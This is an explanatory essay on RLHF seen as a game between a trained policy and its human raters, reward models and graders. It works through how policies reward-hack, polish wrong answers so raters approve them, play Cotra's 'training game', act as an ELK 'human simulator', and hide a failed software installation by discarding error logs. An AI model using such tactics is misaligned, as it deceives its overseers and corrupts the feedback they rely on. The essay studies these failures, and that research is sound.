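# Human evaluators as players in the game a reward-trained language model learns

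## How a language model is trained on judgments of its answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it does, so programmers don't have to write down the goal. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and people judge it mostly by choosing between answers to the same question. Developers fit a second model to those choices, use it to score the language model's answers, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. OpenAI credited the method when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the later models that rely on it.

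This kind of training raises approval, which usually goes with quality. But a person in a hurry may accept a wrong answer that reads well, and the training then strengthens whatever habit produced it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe this as a game with two players. One is the *policy*, the standard name for the model in training, viewed as a rule that turns prompts into answers. The other is an *evaluator*, which may be a *rater* (a person who judges answers), a *reward model* (a model that scores answers in the raters' place) or a *grader* (an automatic judge such as a test suite, an answer key or another language model). Training fits a high-scoring policy to its evaluator's habits, including the bad ones. Experiments are needed to determine how far this goes in real models and whether it ever involves predicting what the evaluator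 believes.

### From raw text to comparisons

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers take a neural network with random parameters and adjust it to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast body of text. Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). The resulting network continues text, which differs from answering a question. When Lambert gave a large pretrained Llama model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

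Developers next train the network to predict good answers to thousands or millions of prompts, token by token. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces a model that replies to questions. So far the network has only learned to imitate text, and nobody has judged anything it wrote.

Human judgment enters the training through comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the modern form of the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Their learning systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to score every attempt. The researchers instead asked contractors to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, which took three to five seconds per choice, and fitted a model to the choices. That model then scored everything the contractors never saw.

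Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Most of their prompts were requests that customers had typed into earlier versions of InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. In an example of a typical pair, from Zeng and colleagues, a student owes a professor an explanation for late work. Raters prefer a draft of a polite apology with a new deadline to advice to say that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it.

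### Turning choices into a score

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To fit it, developers need a rule that connects numbers to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

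A reading test on a long story might offer two answers. Answer A is wrong but makes a confident argument, with two genuine quotations taken out of context. Answer B is right and gives its reason in one plain sentence. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would pick the wrong answer. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction, which depends only on the difference. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices raters actually made.

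Those choices are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of raters whose judgments they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other raters with 70%. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however clear the difference between the clips. Random errors do limited harm because they average out over many comparisons, unlike errors that most raters make in the same direction. If raters regularly take quotations as a sign of correctness, the fitting procedure cannot distinguish this from a sound preference, and it raises the score of answers with quotations.

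### Training against the score

The last step is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and reward. The policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity it maximises is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the supervised fine-tuned model. The number β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the policy's score keeps rising while its answers stop improving. Lambert attributes overoptimisation to the reward signal being "at best a proxy objective".

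The effect of the penalty follows from an exact solution that Zeng and colleagues set out. At the optimum, the policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For two answers this means

P_after(A) / P_after(B) = P_before(A) / P_before(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

Suppose the starting policy in the story gives the wrong answer A 10% of the time and the right answer B 40% of the time, a ratio of 0.25. With β at 0.5, the one-point advantage in score multiplies this ratio by exp(2), about 7.4. The ratio becomes 1.85, so the wrong answer is almost twice as common as the right one. With β at 2, the ratio rises only to 0.41. A strong penalty slows the drift towards answers that merely score well, but it also slows every other change, including those the developers want.

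Raters have no part in this step. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it carried no human labels at all.

### Graders in place of raters

When a task has a checkable result, developers can often do without raters and reward models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual rule-based reward, in which a program compares the policy's final answer with the known one. The policy must put its answer inside an agreed marker so that the program can find it, and a separate part of the reward checks that it did. Lambert and co-workers named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in late 2024. For softer criteria, such as clear reasoning, developers use another language model to judge the answer.

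Developers have since come to rely on graders for much of the training. Tülu 3, the open recipe the name comes from, used about a million preference pairs and only some 10,000 checkable prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its R1 model with a long stage of checkable reasoning problems at the center and added reward models for general preferences at the end. Lambert reports that in several recipes from 2026, developers train separate specialists by reinforcement learning and merge them into one model, with nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. A current model has therefore usually learned from many evaluators.

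An automatic grader is not subject to fatigue, but like a human evaluator, it checks only part of what matters. An answer key passes a correct number that the policy reached by bad reasoning, and a test suite passes a program that fails on some input the tests leave out.

### True, human and training reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that are often all called "reward". The *true reward* measures whether the answer is right. Determining this may take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale. The *human reward* measures whether a person, usually working alone and with limited time, approves of the answer. The *training reward* is the score that the learning algorithm receives from a reward model or a grader.

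The wrong answer about the story scores differently on each reward. Its true reward is 0, because the story contradicts it. A rater with three minutes and a text of 5,000 tokens looks up the two quotations, finds both and approves the answer, so the human reward is 1. The training reward is 1.5, higher than the correct answer's, because the reward model learned from people who had made the same mistake with similar answers. The policy can therefore increase its training reward by producing more answers of this kind.

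This is a case of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Many known cases deceive nobody. Wen and colleagues recall a summarising model that earned high marks on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, with summaries that were barely readable. The model's training reward rose but its human reward did not, and anyone who read the summaries could reject them. An answer that raises the human reward without raising the true reward is more dangerous, because it persuades the person who should reject it.

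Misleading people is also harder to learn, because in most pipelines the policy's training depends on the reward model's scores and never on a live reaction from the people behind them. A policy can therefore come to mislead people only if behaviour it learned from the reward model also works on them. If a reward model happens to give high scores to a meaningless string of characters, the policy may learn to produce the string, but raters will reject it on sight. A trick is much more likely to work on people if it exploits a weakness that the reward model took from its raters.

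Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they built a grader that imitated how human raters worked. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the grader gave full reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests available. Its verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two humans and only 0.49 between human verdicts and actual correctness. A policy that learned to satisfy the grader had therefore also learned something about satisfying human raters. The researchers ran a human study to measure whether people then became worse at spotting errors.

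The policy is not completely separated from the raters, because developers can collect new comparisons of the trained policy's answers, fit a new reward model and train the policy again. In each round, raters may again approve answers that are persuasive but wrong. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this retraining, though most of their comparisons were of answers from models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning.

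### The rater as a player

The vocabulary of game theory fits this arrangement closely. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches game theory's terms to those of reinforcement learning, and the rater can illustrate the main ones. A *player* is anyone or anything that chooses among actions and has something to gain; the rater chooses whether to approve. A *strategy*, called a policy in reinforcement learning, assigns an action to each situation the player may face, such as "approve if the quotations are in the text". A *payoff* is the number a player tries to maximize. Wen and colleagues paid raters $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so the monetary part of their raters' payoffs is known.

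A *belief* is a set of probabilities over things the player cannot see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees some evidence, forms a belief about what really happened, and tends to choose whatever looks best on average under that belief. A *best response* is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. Suppose the two quotations leave a rater 60% sure that answer A is right. Approving it earns 0.6 × $3 + 0.4 × $1.50 = $2.40 on average, and rejecting it earns $2.10. Approval is the best response to that belief, even though the answer is wrong. Misleading evidence is enough to cause this mistake, even when the rater is careful and rational.

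Trusting answers with quotations makes sense only while those answers are mostly right, and training can change that. A fixed evaluator keeps its rule when this happens, while an adaptive one revises it. Garrido-Merchán points out that when no other player changes strategy, the remaining player faces an ordinary optimisation problem. A policy trained against a fixed reward model faces this kind of problem.

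Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of a cooperative two-player game, in which a human and a robot both try to maximize the human's reward and the human can act only by stating preferences. But the algorithm trains the robot to maximize a training reward, so the two players' interests differ wherever that reward doesn't match what the human wants.

The same project produced an early demonstration, years before anyone trained a chat assistant this way. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects while raters judged it from video. It learned instead to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to them. The raters approved, although the robot's true reward was zero.

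The 2017 system kept sending people clips of the robot's latest attempts throughout training, so the raters' own choices reinforced the pose, and the behaviour did not have to carry over from a stand-in. Christiano and colleagues had found that collecting fresh judgments throughout training stops a policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model. It does not protect against a flaw in what the raters can see. Trial and error would find the pose as long as raters kept preferring it, so the case does not show that the robot represented a camera or a viewer. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the raters judge depth.

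## What kind of player the evaluator is

Few of the evaluators who train language models are like poker opponents. In a two-player poker game, every chip one side wins comes from the other, so a player who keeps losing to the same bluff has good reason to stop falling for it. A rater wants the model's answer to be right, but may lose little by approving a wrong one and may never learn of the mistake.

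### Two questions about an evaluator

Evaluators differ in two ways. The first is whether they adapt, meaning that they change how they judge in response to what the policy does. The second is whether they want what the policy's designers want. Because software has no wants, the second test for a reward model or a grader is whether its makers intended it to reward the answers the designers are after.

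| Evaluator | Does it adapt to the policy? | Does it want what the designers want? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | Slowly, if at all | Nominally: wants correct answers, but also wages and an early finish |
| Frozen reward model | No | Nominally: it reproduces raters' choices, errors included |
| Regularly retrained reward model | Between rounds of training, not within a round | Nominally, for the same reason |
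| Red-teamer | Yes | Yes |
| Poker opponent | Yes | No |

A red-teamer attacks a model at its developers' request, looking for prompts on which it fails. For the policy, this is much like poker, since red-teamers and poker opponents both search for weak points and try something else when one stops working. But a red-teamer reports the weak points to the designers, who can repair them, while a poker opponent keeps the winnings. The second question is about the designers rather than the policy because an evaluator can help the people who built the policy while trying to lower its score.

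The paid rater is harder to classify. Raters may adapt by starting to distrust a trick they have seen fifty times. But raters who finish all their comparisons before training never see the trained policy's answers, so any suspicion comes too late to affect a score.

None of the five is both fixed and opposed to the designers. A poker program that plays from an unchanging chart would be both, and an opponent who found a weakness in it could exploit that weakness repeatedly. A friendly evaluator with an unchanging weakness is just as exploitable, because how long a trick works depends on whether the evaluator adapts, not on its intentions.

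### Cooperative in name

Most evaluators of language models are *nominally cooperative*. They want correct answers, but time pressure, the shortcuts they use and the rules that set their pay can all lead them to wrong verdicts.

The rater from the reading test, who was 60% sure of answer A, earned $2.40 on average by approving it, out of a possible $3. Suppose that reading the whole story would take another fifteen minutes and make the rater certain of the correct answer. The expected pay would rise to $3, a gain of 60 cents. If new questions are waiting, and each takes three minutes and leaves the rater about equally sure, the rater could answer five of them in the same fifteen minutes and earn $12 on average. Under this pay rule, a rater who reads the whole story gives up $11.40 to get one verdict right. An employer can't easily fix this by paying for correct verdicts, because that requires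 knowing the correct answers, and an employer who knew them all would have little need for raters.

Economists study such arrangements as principal–agent problems, in which one party sets incentives for another who has desires of their own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes these problems from the ones AI designers face. An employee has private desires, whereas a machine's objective goes wrong only because its designers know something about what they want that the machine lacks; if they could write down the correct reward, they could program it in. RLHF combines the two problems. The designers hire raters, who have desires of their own, and then train a policy on the raters' choices as though these were pure information about what people want. A verdict that a rater rushed in order to earn more is recorded in the same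 way as any other preference.

Evaluators would take some shortcuts however they were paid. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) lists errors of judgment that people make even with their own money and health at stake. They like quick fixes, such as diet pills and subprime loans. They spend too little on preventing rare disasters, and they are slow to notice harms that fall lightly on many people. Evaluators could therefore reward a policy that manages a company's supply chain for improving day-to-day efficiency, and overlook that it has made the company less resilient to a rare shortage.

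### Assistance games

A fully cooperative human is a useful standard of comparison, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the formal case, now usually known as an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human and a robot, who act in a shared world. At each step both see the current state s and choose actions, a_H for the human and a_R for the robot. Both then receive the same payoff,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

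where θ is a set of numbers describing what the human values. Chance draws θ at the start and reveals it only to the human. The robot knows the range of possibilities and how likely each one is, and it can watch what the human does. Since the payoffs are identical, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although the rules mention neither activity.

In the paper's example, the human moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

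A human whose θ is 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1.00, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the items are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

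The same arithmetic shows when the human should teach. Making two staples leads to 92 staples over both turns, worth 92 × (1 − θ), while making one staple and one paperclip leads to a total value of 51. Making one of each is better than making two staples when θ is above 41/92, and better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, so the human should make one of each for any θ from about 0.45 to 0.55. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

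Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' general result is that when a robot plays the best response to a human who simply does the task well, doing the task well may not be the human's best response to that robot. In simulations with 500 random sets of values, a robot watching someone move around a grid inferred the values better from routes chosen to teach than from routes chosen to score. The robot did best when it expected the human to be moderately rational. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, too many different sets of values predicted the same route. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve such games that also doesn't require assuming the human is rational. In their larger problems, too, the human taught and the robot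 interpreted the actions as teaching.

In the best joint strategy, the robot needs to know only the current state and its own belief about θ, which is a belief about the human, so modelling the other player is an ordinary part of cooperation. This is harmless because the payoff depends on what happens and what the human values, not on what the human *thinks* happened. A false impression therefore doesn't in itself raise the robot's payoff. In RLHF, however, the score is a judgment or a prediction of one, so a false impression can raise it directly.

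The assistance game is also idealized in a second way. Its best solution assumes that the two players can agree on a joint strategy before the human learns θ, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program both players. A rater has even less opportunity to teach than the human in their game. Developers ask the rater which of two answers is better, and the rater cannot reply that both are bad in a way the model could learn from.

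### How a fixed evaluator leaves only one player

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with an earlier model of assistance, by Fern and co-workers, that treats the human as part of the environment and so removes the human's incentive to teach. Training against a frozen reward model similarly removes the rater as a player in the game.

Let e(x, a) be the score that the evaluator gives to answer a on prompt x. For a rater, this can be the probability of approval. The rater may arrive at a verdict by looking up quotations, forming a belief and choosing the best response to that belief, but all of this ends in a verdict, and across many raters the verdicts average out to one number for each prompt and answer. If the evaluator is fixed, that number stays the same however often the policy has used a trick before. The policy's average payoff is then

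J(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) e(x, a),

where p(x) is how often prompt x comes up and π(a | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer a to it. Only π can change. The evaluator has become a feature of the surroundings, like the walls of a maze, and the policy's best response is to give each prompt the answer with the highest e.

A one-player problem of this kind is usually called a Markov decision process, in which a single decision-maker acts and fixed probabilities determine what happens next and what reward it receives. If the evaluator adapts, its score e(x, a, π) also depends on the policy π, and an answer that scores well today may score badly tomorrow because the policy has been giving it. Garrido-Merchán therefore treats the Markov decision process as only an analogy for the problem a learner faces among other players, one that fails when those players are learning too. When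 a reward model is regularly retrained, the policy faces a one-player problem within each round and a different one in the next.

Trial and error can solve a one-player problem without any theory of where the scores come from. Suppose the policy chooses between a few styles of answer. In the simplest version of the learning algorithm, the push on each style is proportional to

π(style) × (score of the style − average score).

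Styles that score above average become more common, and the others become rarer. The algorithm uses the scores and the policy's own probabilities, and doesn't refer to raters, beliefs or reasons. If raters trust quotations, they score answers with quotations higher, and the policy gradually uses more quotations. The policy can end up playing the best response to a person's beliefs without representing those beliefs.

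This process can reward only the tricks that the policy happens to try, so it can miss others that would have worked well. Some learning methods come with proofs that they reach the best possible policy, but Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects that the proofs assume conditions no realistic system meets, such as trying every action. In practice, a policy finds improvements near its existing behaviour. For a language model, that includes most of the ways people have tried to sound convincing.

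### What polishing pays

An illustration with invented numbers shows the size of the incentive. A model answers half of its questions correctly. Raters approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so the total approval is

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65, or 65%.

The model then learns to polish its answers with a confident tone, a tidy structure and a quotation or two. Polishing does nothing for the right answers but raises approval of the wrong ones to 65%. The total is now

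0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.775, or 77.5%.

After polishing, the model's accuracy is still 50%, but the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts as right, has risen from 40% to 65%. The share of approved answers that are right has fallen from 69% to 58%. Because the evaluator approves more answers overall, anyone who tracked approval alone would conclude that the model had improved.

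Without polish, the model would have to answer 75% of the questions correctly to gain as much, since 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.40 also comes to 0.775. Polishing therefore raises approval as much as correcting half of the model's errors, and for a hard subject it is likely to be much easier to learn. Polishing also weakens the later incentive to improve, because correcting a wrong answer then raises the chance of approval by 25 percentage points, instead of the 50 points (from 40% to 90%) it would add without polish.

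If the policy starts by polishing half of its answers, its average score is 71.25%. Polished answers score 6.25 points above that and plain ones 6.25 points below, so each update makes polishing more common. An evaluator that compared its past approvals with the truth could notice the decline from 69% to 58% and become stricter, but a fixed evaluator does not, so the policy keeps polishing.

### Why a capable policy might model its evaluator anyway

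The reduction to one player proves that a policy can exploit an evaluator without modelling it. Large language models might still model the evaluator, because they already know a great deal about people when reinforcement learning begins.

Cotra argues that broad training favours general understanding over separate habits. A model that predicts only wedding announcements from one newspaper can memorise them, but one that must predict many kinds of text very accurately has too much to memorise, and rough statistics are not accurate enough. Training therefore pushes it towards principles that cover many cases, including an intuitive psychology. The same reasoning applies to training on human approval. A policy could learn separate tricks for essays, computer programs and medical questions, or it could learn what raters know, like and overlook, and work out the trick for each prompt. With enough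 kinds of prompt, the general model of the rater may be easier to learn.

Cotra applies this to an imaginary future model, Alex, which a company trains with human feedback on a wide range of hard tasks until it can do scientific research by itself. Alex would have plenty of evidence about its evaluators from their ratings, its conversations with them, what it has read about machine learning, and its own work on training other models. It would be like a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking of essays. Cotra predicts that Alex would be "playing the training game", meaning that it would make its behaviour look as desirable as possible to its evaluators and knowingly disregard their intent wherever the two conflict. If the medieval Church had trained Alex and Alex had discovered that the earth goes round the sun, it would have received more reward by concealing this.

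Cotra's prediction assumes that Alex is a skilled planner with a detailed understanding of its own training, and that the company takes only simple precautions. The prediction is more about strategy than motive, since a model could play the training game because it values reward or because a high score helps it achieve some other goal.

Meinke's *Physics of RL* puts the argument from breadth into a toy mathematical model. In the model, reasoning about reward competes with behaviours that score well without it. Even if such reasoning is very rare at the start, it becomes dominant by the end if the training tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at first, the more diversity this takes. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, the boundary between runs where it becomes dominant and runs where it doesn't is close to a straight line. The model shows that the argument is coherent, but it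 doesn't establish which side of the boundary a real training run falls on.

### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the most precise version of a system that models its evaluator. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. In some sequences, a thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a convincing fake. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the theft. The designers add a reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

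Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer. In the training cases people believe the truth, so the two give identical answers. When a theft doesn't show on camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

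People who label training data also make mistakes. When the human simulator can predict a mistake, it reproduces the wrong label, which gives it an advantage over the direct translator. Regular errors, such as trusting quotations, give it this advantage, but random slips do not.

Penalties on complexity or computing time may also favour the human simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu observe that its complexity depends only on the complexity of the human's picture of the world. The direct translator has to connect that picture to the predictor's, and if the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or something stranger, the translation may grow without any obvious limit. A penalty on complexity would then select the wrong reporter. A penalty on computing time could favour the direct translator, because it can look up conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the human simulator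 has to work through a person's whole view of the scene to answer a single question. This advantage disappears if human reasoning about the training cases takes little computation to imitate, and the three leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of cases could preserve it.

They reject any training strategy for which they can construct one plausible failure. This method shows that a human simulator could arise, but gives little evidence of how often one would. They write that it is "not obvious" which of the two reporters training would find. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its original report, discusses proposals to recognise a human simulator by its contents. The simulator should contain a description of how people think, so its internal activity should help another model to predict human behaviour.

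### Why cheap habits may be enough

Turner disputes the assumption that training for reward produces a system that aims at reward. In the essay's central example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that were active beforehand, such as recognising trash and moving it to the can. The robot may also know that the button exists and what it does. But planning to get the button pressed has never led to a reward, so training has not strengthened that kind of planning.

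Turner argues that selecting systems for earning a lot of reward need not produce systems that pursue it, even if those would earn the most. Evolution, for example, selected for the number of descendants and produced creatures that care about food, friends and much else. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the room, training favours systems that seek red objects just as much as systems that seek reward.

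The quotations in the reading test work the same way. An answer with two quotations scores well, and the update strengthens whatever produced them. The source might be a thought about the rater's limited time, but it might equally be a tendency to quote when discussing fiction, which is simpler and already present after pretraining.

It is less certain how far this applies to language models. Turner limits the argument to a family of algorithms that adjust a policy directly from its rewards, and acknowledges not having analysed what happens when the policy begins as a pretrained language model. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdraws one of the original arguments, that a system would learn about reward too late for thoughts about reward to become its main motive. Language models are trained on text about reward before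 reinforcement learning begins, so those thoughts are already available for training to strengthen. Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

The later essay also distinguishes pursuing the reward signal from solving a task in an unintended way, such as writing a program that contains the expected test results instead of computing them. Turner classes nearly all known reward hacking as the latter, and cites an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter on the essay takes a middle position, arguing that models like OpenAI's o3 sometimes do strange new things that no one explicitly rewarded, provided these fit what the model treats as solving the task. According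 to the commenter, "the task" is closer to what the grader scores than to what people intended. If that is right, old habits are too narrow an explanation of the model's behaviour, even though it does not pursue reward for its own sake.

Turner's argument is about goals, but the human simulator doesn't need a goal to represent what a person would believe and answer accordingly. A policy might likewise represent its rater just to complete the sentence in front of it. So even if reward never becomes the policy's goal, the policy may still model the people who give it. The simpler claim that habits take less computation and get as much reward does count against evaluator modelling.

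Whether they earn as much depends on how varied the evaluators and prompts are. Suppose half the raters approve long wrong answers 65% of the time and short wrong answers 40% of the time, and the other half do the reverse. A policy that always writes long answers gets 52.5% of its wrong answers approved. A policy that can tell the raters apart and gives each the length they prefer gets 65% approved. If all the raters prefer long answers, telling them apart doesn't increase approval. A frozen reward model with one large weakness is like the case where all the raters agree, and a simple habit is enough to exploit it. Models that have learned from many reward models and graders, as most current ones have, are closer to the case where raters differ.

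Developers cannot tell from high scores which kind of policy they have obtained. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) observe that the rival predictions about what training produces share a justification, because each predicted outcome would lead to behaviour that training rewards. These outcomes include pursuit of reward, a bundle of context-dependent habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The difference between such policies appears only when something about the evaluator changes.

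### Habits, variation and beliefs

This gives three levels of playing an evaluator, which call for different evidence.

At the level of *rewarded habits*, the policy does what has scored well, whoever is judging. It puts quotations into its answers about stories because answers with quotations earned approval, and it would do the same for a reader who had memorised the story and could not be fooled by them. A habit like this can still mislead people badly, and it is enough to explain the polishing in the worked example.

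A policy at the level of *behaviour that varies with the evaluator* gives different answers depending on who or what will judge them. It might add quotations when a prompt suggests a human reader and leave them out when a program will check the answer against a key. This is more than a uniform habit, but it may be only two habits and a cue that selects between them. If training paired a certain phrase with human raters, that phrase can trigger the quotations, much as the word "poem" triggers line breaks, without the policy representing what the reader knows.

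At the level of *action on beliefs about the evaluator*, the policy represents what its evaluator believes or rewards and uses that to choose its answer. It would quote misleadingly from the final chapter because this rater has not read that far, and would stop if it learned that the rater had finished the book, even if no such case had come up in training. The human simulator and Cotra's Alex both belong at this level. The form that researchers have studied most directly is *reward-seeking*, behaviour that changes with what the model believes its grader rewards. They change what a model believes about its grader and check whether its answers change too. Reading a model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for such tests. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose reasoning contains so many layers of guesses about what "they would want me to think"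 that it supports nearly any interpretation.

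## What pays when the evaluator sees only part of the work

The polishing example assumed its approval rates, but in practice these rates depend on what the evaluator sees and concludes. Lang and colleagues built a model that uses the task, the evidence that reaches the evaluator and the evaluator's beliefs to predict which behaviour RLHF will favour. They had in mind systems that do much of their work out of sight. ChatGPT users, for instance, rate answers that may draw on web pages they never see.

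### How the work looks

Let s stand for everything that happens while a policy works on a task, and o(s) for the part the evaluator sees, such as a log file. The true return G(s) is the total reward for what happened, measured by what the evaluator really values. After seeing o, the evaluator gives each possible course of events s′ a probability B(s′ | o). The *apparent return* is the average of the true return under this belief:

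G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′), summed over every s′.

Raters choose between two pieces of work by comparing apparent returns, with the same kind of random error as in the Bradley-Terry model. The learning algorithm, however, treats their choices as judgments of everything that happened. If the same events always leave the same evidence and there are enough comparisons, the fitted reward model equals G_obs plus a constant. RLHF then maximises

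J_obs(π) = Σ P(s | π) × G_obs(s),

where P(s | π) is the probability that policy π brings about s. The designers want it to maximise J(π), which is the same average with G(s) in place of G_obs(s).

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The *overestimation error* E⁺(s) is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* E⁻(s) is the amount by which the apparent return falls short of the true one, or zero if it doesn't. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over everything a policy π might do. A policy can look better without doing better work if it raises E⁺(π) or lowers E⁻(π).

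Lang and colleagues define a failure for each case, and compare the policy π with a policy π* that is truly optimal:

- *Deceptive inflation*: E⁺(π) > E⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). The evaluator overestimates the work more, and the policy scores better.
- *Overjustification*: E⁻(π) < E⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). The evaluator underestimates the work less, but the work itself is worse.

Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrated the two failures in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. He described a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Sweeping dirt under the couch makes the house look cleaner than it is, which is deceptive inflation. The child can also carry the broom through the living room on the way to every other room, so that the parents see work going on. This is overjustification, because it slows the cleaning and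 disturbs the parents, who wanted to watch television.

The comparison with π* is necessary because people can misjudge good policies too. In one of the paper's examples, the best available action looks better than it is because the evaluator can't distinguish it from something even better. So an overestimate alone doesn't prove that training went wrong.

Neither definition refers to what the policy represents, so both cover human simulators and policies that learned by trial and error. Emmons told Filan that the researchers deliberately chose this kind of definition.

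Their main theorem concerns a policy π that is optimal for J_obs but not for J. Compared with any π* that is optimal for J but not for J_obs, π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that at most one of the two errors can be above zero for a given s, so

E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s).

Averaging over what the policy does gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

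The policy π looks better than π* but is worse, so the right-hand side is larger for π. The left-hand side must then be larger too, which requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. A higher E⁺ together with the better appearance is called deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the worse work is called overjustification.

### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's main example, a policy installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The policy first installs a graphics driver, which always works and earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running general calculations on graphics chips. CUDA installs correctly with probability p and earns another 10 points, while a failure loses 5. The policy can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator dislikes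 concealment, so a hidden failure loses a further r points.

A log that mentions only the driver is ambiguous, because the policy may have stopped there or may have failed to install CUDA and hidden it. Let h be the probability that the evaluator gives to the hidden failure. The apparent return is then

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

A visible failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding therefore pays when 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means when

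h < 5 / (5 + r).

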